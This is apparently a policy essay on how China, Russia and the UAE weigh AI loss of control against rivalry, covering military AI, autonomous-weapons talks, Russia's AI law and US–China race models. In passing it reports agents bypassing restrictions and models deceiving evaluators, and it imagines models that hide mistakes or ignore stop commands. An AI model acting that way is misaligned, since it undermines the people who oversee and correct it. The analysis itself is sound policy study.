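Some PLA authors predict that a program like ChatGPT could plan operations, assign objectives and strike targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) finds that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut that can make up for the army's lack of combat experience. Relying on AI this way is risky, because officers who have never fought a war will find it harder to recognise bad advice about how to fight one.

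Other Chinese military authors are more cautious. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* (2025) reports a PLA warning that AI should guide human decisions, not replace them, partly because people must remain accountable. Many of the experts whose work CSET analysed worried that using untrustworthy AI in war might kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start a war that nobody wanted. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* describes a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, which found that many defence experts feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war.

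These experts take loss of control seriously, but they worry mainly about losing battles, killing the wrong people and starting wars, not about an AI that turns against the party. American officers share most of these worries, so the articles are weak evidence that authoritarian rule gives China an extra reason for caution.

### Distrusting officers and machines

The PLA serves the Communist Party, which claims absolute leadership over it. Political commissars share authority with commanders, which gives the party its own representative in the chain of command. AI could strengthen or weaken this arrangement.

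A leader who distrusts his commanders has a reason to prefer machines. An article in War on the Rocks presents Xi's purges and the PLA's growing enthusiasm for AI as two results of the same distrust. Its author studied about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control from the PLA's official newspaper. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that, if corruption continues among senior officers, leaders could turn to AI-assisted command to overcome potential disloyalty. According to Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger*, a US Army report claims that Chinese leaders want to take individual soldiers out of decisions as far as possible because of corruption.

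All three are outsiders' interpretations of Chinese motives. An official newspaper can show what the party wants soldiers to believe about AI, but is unlikely to print that Xi wants software because he cannot trust his generals. NBR is also predicting what might happen, and it lists unreliable AI, poor data and a shortage of skilled people as obstacles.

A leader who insists on command also has a reason to distrust AI. Some PLA authors hope it will let lower-level commanders make more decisions themselves, which may not appeal to a party that places political commissars alongside them. The China analyst Larry Wortzel, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), sees an aggressive push in PLA writings for AI-enabled "kill chains", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, but expects organisational and cultural barriers to hinder it.

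Whether AI strengthens command over weapons depends largely on where the software runs. If Beijing distrusted the commander of a drone brigade, software at headquarters could compare his reports with video from his drones and send him a detailed list of targets, leaving him little room to hesitate or lie. That would give Beijing more control over him. Software inside the drones could weaken Beijing's control, because a drone whose radio link is jammed must either give up or choose a target itself. If it chooses, neither the commander nor Beijing has made the decision. A ruling party that cares about command should therefore favor the headquarters software and be wary of software that lets drones choose targets, but an army that expects heavy jamming will want both.

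When software at headquarters produces the target lists, a commander who only receives them has less chance to object to a bad order the way General Xu did in 1989. If the software has learned the wrong objective, Beijing may have removed the people best placed to notice the error.

The same problem is more dangerous in nuclear command. Xi agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Jamestown Foundation points out that AI could still process early-warning data or help with targeting while people remain part of the decision. Yuan (2026) finds that Chinese experts discuss both the benefits and the risks of using AI in this area. A leader with eight minutes to decide would still be in command, but he would depend almost entirely on the software's analysis of the radar data.

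### The weapons China would ban

China's official position on autonomous weapons appears to demand human control. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to a UN expert group, divides them into acceptable and unacceptable systems. Acceptable weapons always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. China proposed a legal ban on unacceptable weapons, which have five characteristics:

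- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop them after they start.
- They kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban would cover only weapons that have all five characteristics. A drone that hunts for six hours, attacks only tanks and ignores every order to stop would not be banned, because it does not kill indiscriminately and does not learn. It would not meet China's definition of an acceptable weapon either, because nobody can suspend it. China's paper leaves the rules for acceptable weapons to each country and does not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category.

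A weapon with all five characteristics in China's definition would be almost useless to any army, including China's, because it would be as likely to attack its owner's troops as the enemy's. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) concludes that the definition leaves room for many of the weapons China is developing. China used nearly the same definition in 2018, and Lawfare warned that such a ban could be symbolic and make other autonomous weapons seem legitimate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that China has supported a ban only on the use of such weapons.

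The 2022 paper does show that Chinese officials understand the problem of correction. They treat a weapon that nobody can stop as unacceptable in principle, and the fifth characteristic is close to the fear of AI that outgrows its makers. But they also say the main purpose of autonomy is to reduce dependence on "human and external resources". This fits the weak version of the self-interest argument, because China offers to give up only what it would not want anyway.

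### Russia and the vote against a treaty

Russia has resisted a treaty more openly. In November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia stopped them from adopting an agenda on the first day by objecting to observers such as the European Union being present, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the discussions. The countries eventually agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

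Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Activists say armed drones that can choose and strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet in large numbers. Such claims are hard to check from outside because a drone with a human pilot and one that chose its own target can leave the same wreckage. Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a reason to want drones that need less human guidance. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, but manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

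The positions that governments took in late 2026 do not divide neatly by type of regime.

| Country | UN vote in October on negotiating rules | Position in Geneva in November |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Against | Resisted a mandate for a binding treaty |
| Israel | Against | Opposed binding commitments |
| China | Abstained | Supported a new protocol, or was ready to |
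| Iran | Abstained | Supported a new protocol, or was ready to |

Belarus and North Korea also voted against the October resolution, while 163 states voted for it. In Geneva, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) describes the main opponents of binding rules as major arms producers, and arms production explains their opposition better than regime type does. China risked little by seeming open to a protocol, because the convention works by consensus and Russia was already objecting.

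### Is American policy any different?

The United States makes similar promises about human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it committed to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. China's phrase "always under human control" is about as open to interpretation. A UN draft required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack, but American and Russian delegates removed that requirement in September 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine.

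Democracies and autocracies do not differ consistently in their custody of nuclear warheads either. The United States and Russia both keep warheads on missiles that are ready to fire, and both say that being able to launch before an attack lands makes them safer. China has kept nearly all its warheads in storage. If authoritarian rule made leaders keep warheads from their officers, Russia's practice should be closer to China's.

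A ruler's fear of his own officers may still affect his decisions, as Xi's purges suggest. But any nuclear power, democratic or authoritarian, has good reasons to avoid an accidental launch, and any army wants weapons that hit the right target. It would be stronger evidence of specifically authoritarian caution if China rejected an effective autonomous weapon that the United States had already deployed, but no such decision is publicly known.

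## Do other authoritarian governments show the same concern?

If authoritarian rule itself gives governments a reason to fear AI they cannot control, that fear should also appear outside China. In Russia it appears mainly in speeches. Vladimir Putin has begun to warn about AI agents that get around restrictions, while Russia's first AI law mostly concerns who owns the models and where they run. The rulers of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) want agents to take over half of the government's work within two years, and they are judging ministers partly on speed.

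### What Putin fears

In 2017 Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, according to the Russian news agency Regnum. His 2019 decree on national AI strategy opens with the aim of accelerating AI development, according to a copy kept by Moscow State University. His main worry in those years was foreign influence. At the November 2024 meeting of the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign policy forum, he said that AI could not be banned and that foreign platforms shape how people see the world, Rambler reports. He concluded that Russia needed its own "sovereign" AI.

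He started to talk about the machines themselves in 2026. In April he told a meeting on AI development that agents were approaching a new level of independence, which he presented as progress, according to the state news agency TASS. By October he sounded less comfortable. He told the Valdai Club that there was already a known case of an AI making a decision based on its own idea of what was expedient, the business news agency Prime reports, though he did not identify the case. He also praised Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly dismissed a computer's warning of five American missiles, according to the broadcaster RTVI. A ruler can safely tell that story because Petrov doubted a computer rather than an order.

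Putin went further on 26 November at AI Journey, a conference run by the state bank Sber, where he called for a list of steps that agents may not take without human oversight. He also warned that agents were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were bypassing restrictions or trying to, according to TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*. His description of the behaviour was plainer than Xi's public language, which has included the term "loss of control" but no description of it. The break-ins by American companies' agents came to light between Putin's April and November speeches and may explain his change of tone.

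But in November he gave at least as much attention to foreigners. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he warned that someone could covertly use software for their own purposes, or press a "button" and stop everything working, which he said Russia had already experienced. He also said that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people without their noticing. These are fears about independence, security and political control, and only his remarks about agents concern approval and correction.

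He did not propose slowing down for the sake of either. He opposed "excessive bans", and right after calling agents cunning he proposed ways for AI to make and carry out business deals. According to the business daily Kommersant, he asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and an industry alliance to agree on rules for agents and submit them to the government. Many of the organisations writing the first draft would therefore want to sell or use agents. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin has also called for limits on what agents may do, and warned that they can already alter records, start transactions and carry out cyberattacks. The magazine Inc. Russia points out that he set no deadline and announced no new requirements.

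### A stop button in someone else's hands

The button that Putin fears would let a foreign company switch off an AI system that Russia relies on, such as a model that runs its tax service. The company could press it to hurt Russia, or to stop the model if it started deleting tax records. A government that removes the foreign button therefore needs one of its own. Russia's lawmakers have done much more to remove foreign buttons than to create a Russian one.

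For a few months in 2026 they seemed ready to do both. A draft law published on 18 March would have required operators to suspend an AI system immediately if it threatened life, health, property, the environment or state security. Operators would also have had to record incidents and name the people responsible for safety. Important state systems could have used only "trusted" models that met the security requirements of the FSB, Russia's main security service, and a second agency that handles technical security. Citizens could have demanded an explanation of an automated decision and a review involving a person.

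Even this draft had large gaps. According to the law firm BGP Litigation, the draft generally exempted AI used for defence and state security, an exemption that might have covered the police software in the imaginary city. It would have required operators to test whether people could use their systems illegally, which is different from testing whether the systems would ignore their operators.

Most of these provisions did not survive. By 22 June the ministry had dropped the category of trusted models (Meduza, *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, 2026). Three days later it removed users' rights and the operators' duty to test their systems (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Digital Development excluded the design requirement provisions from the bill*, 2026). In the same month, the central bank of India, a democracy, was proposing a kill switch for lenders' AI, a form of control that Russia's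 ministry was leaving out.

Putin signed the law on 26 July. It creates two privileged kinds of large model, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions, which take effect in March 2027:

- The Russian state or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than half of the votes in the company that develops the model.
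- The data centres must be in Russia and belong to a Russian entity.
- The model must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".
- A sovereign model's developer must be able to reproduce the whole development process, while a national model may contain foreign open-source components.

Qualifying developers can get financial support and train their models on government data. RIA Novosti, another state agency, describes a sovereign model as one that a Russian company fully controls at every stage. This control gives Russia independence, but not necessarily the ability to correct the model.

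A company in Moscow could build a model with its own engineers, run it in its own data centre and teach it to praise the traditional family, and the model could meet every condition in the list even if it ignored one stop command in five. The law also requires developers of these models to take security measures, set operating rules and keep enough documentation for others to judge whether the models are safe to use. Officials could interpret that as requiring a stop command that works every time. The detailed rules matter more than the law's 13 articles, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), writing in July in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expected the first of them in the autumn.

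The deletions do not prove that Russian officials think AI is safe. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential council on civil law had criticised the original draft, so some provisions may have been cut because they were badly written. But a government that seriously feared losing control would probably have rewritten the duty to test instead of deleting it.

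Russia may not achieve independence either. Almost all its major AI systems are built on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The regional news agency Tatar-inform says Sber built its GigaChat model from scratch, though large Russian models run on American chips that reach Russia through unofficial channels. The Czech television report *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* (ČT24), however, says that GigaChat's developers drew on Western and Chinese models. Russian companies also make heavy use of the Chinese open-weight models Qwen and DeepSeek, which they run on their own servers.

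If Russia runs a Chinese model from open weights, nobody in China can switch off the copy in Moscow. But the model still has whatever its developers trained into it, including China's "core socialist values" and perhaps a habit of hiding mistakes. That habit would be much harder to find than the values, and the definition of a national model doesn't require Russian engineers to look for it.

### Has Russia slowed anything down?

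At Valdai, Putin spoke of "careful digitalisation", meaning refusing to let AI spread unchecked into areas that matter for people's moral development, according to Russia's Channel Five. Eight weeks later he wanted AI in every part of the economy and people's lives. According to the newspaper Vedomosti, he called its adoption in business operations irreversible and expected AI agents to replace some mid-level specialists. He said AI could help Russia overcome its labour shortage.

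Russian police use AI much as Chinese police do. The Moscow metro's facial-recognition system, Sfera, flags people for detention, including journalists. Russia's Investigative Committee uses similar software to find wanted people and look for patterns in case files, but leaves the final assessment to investigators. *Russia's AI integration in criminal justice*, from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, attributes this limit to the risk of bias and error. As in China, that is a reason to leave the assessment to people only as long as the software makes too many mistakes.

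The new law could still slow some automation. According to Interfax, the government may now restrict certain sensitive state systems to sovereign or national models. If no Russian model is good enough for a task, the ministry will have to wait. But the purpose of this restriction is independence, so the ministry could adopt a good enough Russian model even if nobody had tested it for obedience.

Putin's spokesman said in November 2025 that Putin does not use AI in his work, according to TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*. That would make it harder for an AI to manipulate him directly, the way Harari imagines, but it could still manipulate him indirectly if the officials who write his briefings relied on it.

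### An AI adviser in the cabinet

The UAE's leaders have instead given AI a formal role in government. Since January 2026, a National Artificial Intelligence System has been an advisory member of the cabinet, the ministerial council below it, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said it would analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reports that trials with the cabinet came first. In April 2025, the government had also approved an AI system meant to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*.

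An adviser can't carry out its own recommendations, and ministers can ignore them. The greater risk is having the same adviser at every level. Federal bodies send legislation and policies to the ministerial council, which reviews them and makes recommendations to the cabinet (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*). Suppose a draft law contains a serious flaw, and an adviser at each of these three levels has a 10% chance of missing it. If the advisers are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one system and make the same mistakes, all three miss it one time in ten. Ministers might still notice the flaw themselves, but they would have been told three times that there wasn't one.

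Later in 2026 the government went much further, with a plan to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mohammed says AI can now run a series of actions "without human intervention", which he presents as an advantage. The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards. The cabinet has since approved the first federal services to move to AI agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

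The plan appears to show some caution. Ministries will introduce agents in phases and continuously assess their performance and impact, and the government will train its employees to use them. Sheikh Mohammed did not mention loss of control or any way to stop an agent, but leaders rarely discuss such things when launching a flagship programme, and the rules may exist elsewhere. He did not mention arrests either, so the plan is evidence about administration, not coercion.

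The deadline is more worrying. Suppose an agent that issues business licences starts approving applications it should refuse. The minister can suspend it for three months while engineers find out why, and fall behind colleagues whose agents are still running, or she can call the problem minor and fix it later. A ruler who feared losing control would reward her for suspending the agent, but this one has announced that he will reward speed.

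### Three governments, too many explanations

| | China | Russia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders talk about | Loss of control, with little detail | Agents that evade limits, and foreign control | Speed and efficiency |
| Main known requirements | Political tests for public chatbots | Ownership, location and values, for models that seek special status | Phased introduction and impact assessment |
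| Automation delayed for fear of losing control | No known case | No known case | No known case |
| Position in AI | Builds models close to the frontier | Builds weaker models and borrows foreign ones | Aims to lead in government use |

One possible explanation is that governments whose countries build AI have different fears from those that buy it. Chinese engineers see their own models deceive evaluators, and some of these engineers help write the standards. A government that gets its models from abroad has fewer such engineers and is more likely to worry about the supplier. This explanation fits the Russian law well. It doesn't fit Putin's remarks about cunning agents, since Russia is far from the frontier of AI development, though he could have learned about such agents from the news.

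The UAE has no frontier developer either, yet its leaders did not mention foreign suppliers when they announced these plans. A government's concern probably depends more on who its suppliers are than on whether it buys from abroad. Foreign software companies have already left Russia, and Putin expects its enemies to cut it off again. A government on better terms with its suppliers might hardly think about being cut off, and might even be glad that an experienced foreign company could help it stop a faulty system.

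The type of authoritarian rule could matter too. The Chinese Communist Party expects to outlive Xi, and it has journals, committees and standards bodies where specialists can warn about dangers that develop slowly. Putin's rule is more personal, so a warning may get attention only if it interests him. But the Emirati ruling families also expect to pass power to their heirs, which should make them patient, yet they have set the shortest deadline of the three governments.

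A shortage of staff better explains the hurry to adopt AI. A ruler will accept more risk from AI when it becomes harder to rely on people, whether because they are disloyal or because there are too few of them. Putin himself links AI to a shortage of workers, although he is talking about workers in general and not about loyal policemen. UAE citizens are a small minority of the country's residents, so its rulers have few of their own people to staff a large bureaucracy. China has far more officials and could wait longer, but it hasn't clearly done so.

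With three countries and at least three possible explanations, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. The countries also differ in size, wealth and enemies, and most of the evidence about Russia and the UAE consists of speeches, announcements and summaries of one law. This evidence can show that an authoritarian government doesn't have to put controllability before speed, but not how often such governments do. Vietnam would make a useful fourth case because a communist party rules it but its developers are not close to the frontier. If Vietnamese officials worried mostly about foreign suppliers, that would support the explanation based on whether a country builds or buys AI. If they required developers to prove that they could interrupt an agent, party rule would seem more important, and Vietnam would have gone further than China.

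## Does rivalry between great powers override caution?

Vietnam isn't racing to build frontier AI, so it wouldn't fall behind in that race if it made developers prove that they can interrupt their AI agents. China is in the race, and if its government held back Chinese models for a year of tests, its leaders would have to consider how far American companies might advance in the meantime. American leaders would face the same question about China. Each government may therefore fear losing control of AI and still decide that slowing down is too risky.

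### A race between two governments

Suppose China and the United States each choose whether to race, by training and releasing models as fast as they can, or to slow down for more testing. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 10 points and the other loses 10. If they make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Each country also faces expected harm from loss of control, whichever country's AI causes it. If the danger is moderate, the expected harm to each is 10 points when both race, 6 when only one does and 2 when neither does. If the danger is severe, the figures are 20, 15 and 2. These numbers are illustrative.

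| China | United States | China's result, moderate danger | China's result, severe danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | −10 | −20 |
| Races | Slows | +4 | −5 |
| Slows | Races | −16 | −25 |
| Slows | Slows | −2 | −2 |

When the danger is moderate, racing is best for China whatever the United States does. If the United States slows down, China gains 4 points by racing and loses 2 by slowing. If the United States races, China loses 10 by racing and 16 by slowing. The same is true for the United States, so both race and lose 10 points each, although they would have lost only 2 each if both had slowed.

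When the danger is severe, China does best by matching what the United States does. If the United States slows, China loses 2 points by slowing and 5 by racing. If the United States races, China loses 20 points by racing and 25 by slowing. With these numbers, China should slow only if it thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that the United States will too. That is a lot of confidence to have in a rival, especially since the Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, a secret germ-weapons programme, after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

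Great powers might still race to build AI even if it were more dangerous. Suppose the danger were 100 points if both the United States and China raced, 95 if only one did and 2 if neither did. If the United States raced, China would too, because joining in would add only 5 points of danger, while falling behind would do 10 points of harm. A leader can be terrified of AI and still race if he believes that someone else will build it regardless.

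But some of the dangers that should worry an autocrat affect only his own country. If police software hides unrest from the ruler in Beijing, nobody in Washington suffers. Suppose racing exposes a ruler to 12 points of this kind of danger and adds nothing to the danger that both sides share. If racing improves his position by only 10 points whatever his rival does, he should slow down even if he does so alone. An autocrat who fears that his own AI will turn on him could therefore be more likely to stay cautious despite rivalry than one who fears a worldwide disaster.

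A ruler can often avoid the danger at home without slowing down, because he can build the most capable model in the world without letting it dispatch police patrols. He could race to build the model and keep it well away from his police and his palace, though his security services would probably ask to use it.

### What makes a race more dangerous

Governments can also choose how careful to be, not just whether to race or slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

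A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where μ is how much capability matters relative to cutting corners, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If μ is 2 and e is still 1, two teams choose complete safety.

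The model's least expected result is that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams and a μ of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

This complicates any agreement between the two governments to slow down, since each would need to know something about the other's progress to check that it wasn't cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust, and suggest that rivals who trust each other might agree to be more careful than the model predicts.

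In the model, when everyone's capability is known, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. This supports American limits on chip sales to China on safety grounds, because a larger lead would give American companies more time for testing. But the limits could also make the two sides more hostile. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 50%. If export controls widen the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 44%. American companies would also have to use their lead for testing, which is an assumption of the model.

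Enmity plays roughly the same role as the 10-point advantage in the example with two governments. If the advantage were worth 14 points instead of 10, China would race even when the danger was severe and the United States had slowed down. Both models also assume that being first matters a great deal, which may not be true if most of AI's benefit comes from using it widely.

### Is China sprinting towards general AI?

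Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. American laboratories openly pursue it, but researchers disagree about how much China's leaders want it.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is now a top priority for Beijing. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August the State Council issued its AI Plus plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks Beijing wants both wide use of AI and breakthroughs towards AGI, though many commentators took the plan as a sign that it cared mainly about applications. Wide use brings money and political support, while breakthroughs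 serve the policy of self-reliance by giving China advanced AI that foreigners cannot withhold.

Some of Johnson's evidence is strong. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". But much of the rest is local or indirect. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, and the competitions he describes in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for applications. He acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI "a certainty", but his company sells AI.

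The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, gives nearly the opposite account. He compares the American pursuit of AGI to a quest for divine enlightenment, while China, he says, is pragmatically developing specialised systems that bring returns. Rebecca Arcesati, introducing his essay, agrees that China's leaders have so far seemed to favour applying AI to particular uses. But she calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

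China's chip purchases give Di some support. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with an American licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably buy every good chip it could, but China's seems willing to give up some computing power for independence. Bessent was defending American policy, though, and Chinese companies may be in more of a hurry than their government. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia chips that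 the United States bars from export to China.

The dispute matters because it is partly about how much China would gain by coming first or lose by coming second. If the leader gained only 3 points and the other side lost only 3, instead of 10 each, China would do better to slow down even when the danger was only moderate, whatever the United States did. A government that expects to benefit mainly from using AI in factories and hospitals would probably lose little by having the second-best model.

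But a government that prefers applications isn't necessarily cautious. Di wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, which would be a race for customers. AI Plus also calls for "human–machine symbiosis" in social governance, which Johnson takes to mean agents in public administration and security. Those agents would endanger the ruler more directly than a more capable model in a laboratory would. Johnson argues convincingly that China's leaders want frontier models, but less convincingly that they would take reckless risks to reach AGI first.

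### A slowdown on American terms

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development, which gave Beijing a concrete plan to comment on. He wrote that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also wanted Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machinery out of China, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely.

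The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to curb China's AI development. The editorial, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, also used the fear of losing control to argue against American restrictions, saying that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". In The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang points out that Amodei wants China's cooperation in pacing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead.

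Xiang has a point. In the example with two governments, when the danger is severe, China would lose 2 points under a slowdown that left the two countries level, but 12 under one that locked in an American advantage worth 10. In the second case it would do better to keep racing and lose 5, as long as it thought it could overtake the Americans while they slowed. Even a Chinese leader who was very worried about loss of control could therefore reject Amodei's plan.

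Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Chip controls are a way to handle this without relying on trust, since American companies can slow down more safely if Chinese ones can't speed up. But the controls also give China less reason to agree to slow down.

Chinese state media opposed the call to slow down but did not reject the danger itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily suspected Amodei of trying to hold back China's progress, but still wanted the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. On 14 September, the day the Global Times attack made news abroad, TC260 published the version of its safety framework that covers models that deceive their evaluators. The Chinese authorities could take that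 danger seriously and still refuse to slow down, much as Gao Wen did in Hong Kong.

### "Whoever wins SI wins"

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" (SI), his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at their summit that day. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, called the SI Dialogue, but on that occasion Trump, an elected leader, resisted limits more openly than Xi, an autocrat.

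The Trump administration tightened the limits on chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen. The new rule requires a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that would give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Guo Jiakun, China's foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

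The rule could have a large effect. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, Singh reports. Losing that access would slow Chinese developers but might not make them more careful. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power, 25 of them rented abroad, and uses 10 for safety tests. If it lost the rented units and needed 70 for its next model, it would have only 5 left for safety tests.

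The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In January 2026, the Commerce Department eased its rules for certain chips, replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences for China with case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). American officials disagree about whether to allow the sales, so Beijing can't be sure which policy will last and has another reason to build its own chips.

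After returning from Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. At the same press conference he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026). Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead," and saw no conflict between racing and the leaders' understanding that people should be involved in military decisions. He may be right, but largely because having people approve major military operations would not make either country fall behind. A promise to delay the next model by a year would be much harder to reconcile with racing.

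### Would defeat be as bad as losing control?

Both leaders evidently think it matters who wins. It is less clear whether Xi thinks an American victory would threaten the party's survival as much as an AI that nobody could control would. No Chinese leader is known to have publicly ranked the two threats.

The Chinese Communist Party has reasons to fear losing the AI race to the United States. A much stronger American AI might get into Chinese networks, spread political messages that censors couldn't stop, or help the US military find China's missiles. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote about several threats of this sort but did not mention a Chinese system disobeying the party. Losing would also embarrass the party, because it claims credit for China's rise.

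Still, a regime can survive being second in AI. China has trailed the United States for years while the Communist Party has remained firmly in power. Its nuclear weapons also make it very dangerous to attack, unless AI becomes good enough to neutralise them. A country that falls behind may have time to copy its rival, buy from it or bargain with it, while a ruler who loses control of his AI may have no chance to recover.

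Defeat therefore seems less deadly than losing control of AI, but a ruler may think it much more likely. Suppose he sees a 40% chance that China will fall far behind, and thinks this would bring down the regime one time in ten. That is a 4% risk to his rule. If he puts the chance of losing control at 3%, he will consider defeat the greater threat, even if he is sure that he would not survive a loss of control. He should then compare how much racing changes each risk, but he may not do so.

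The information he receives also favours racing. He hears about every impressive American model within hours of its release, but he may never hear that a Chinese model is hiding its mistakes.

### What an accident might change

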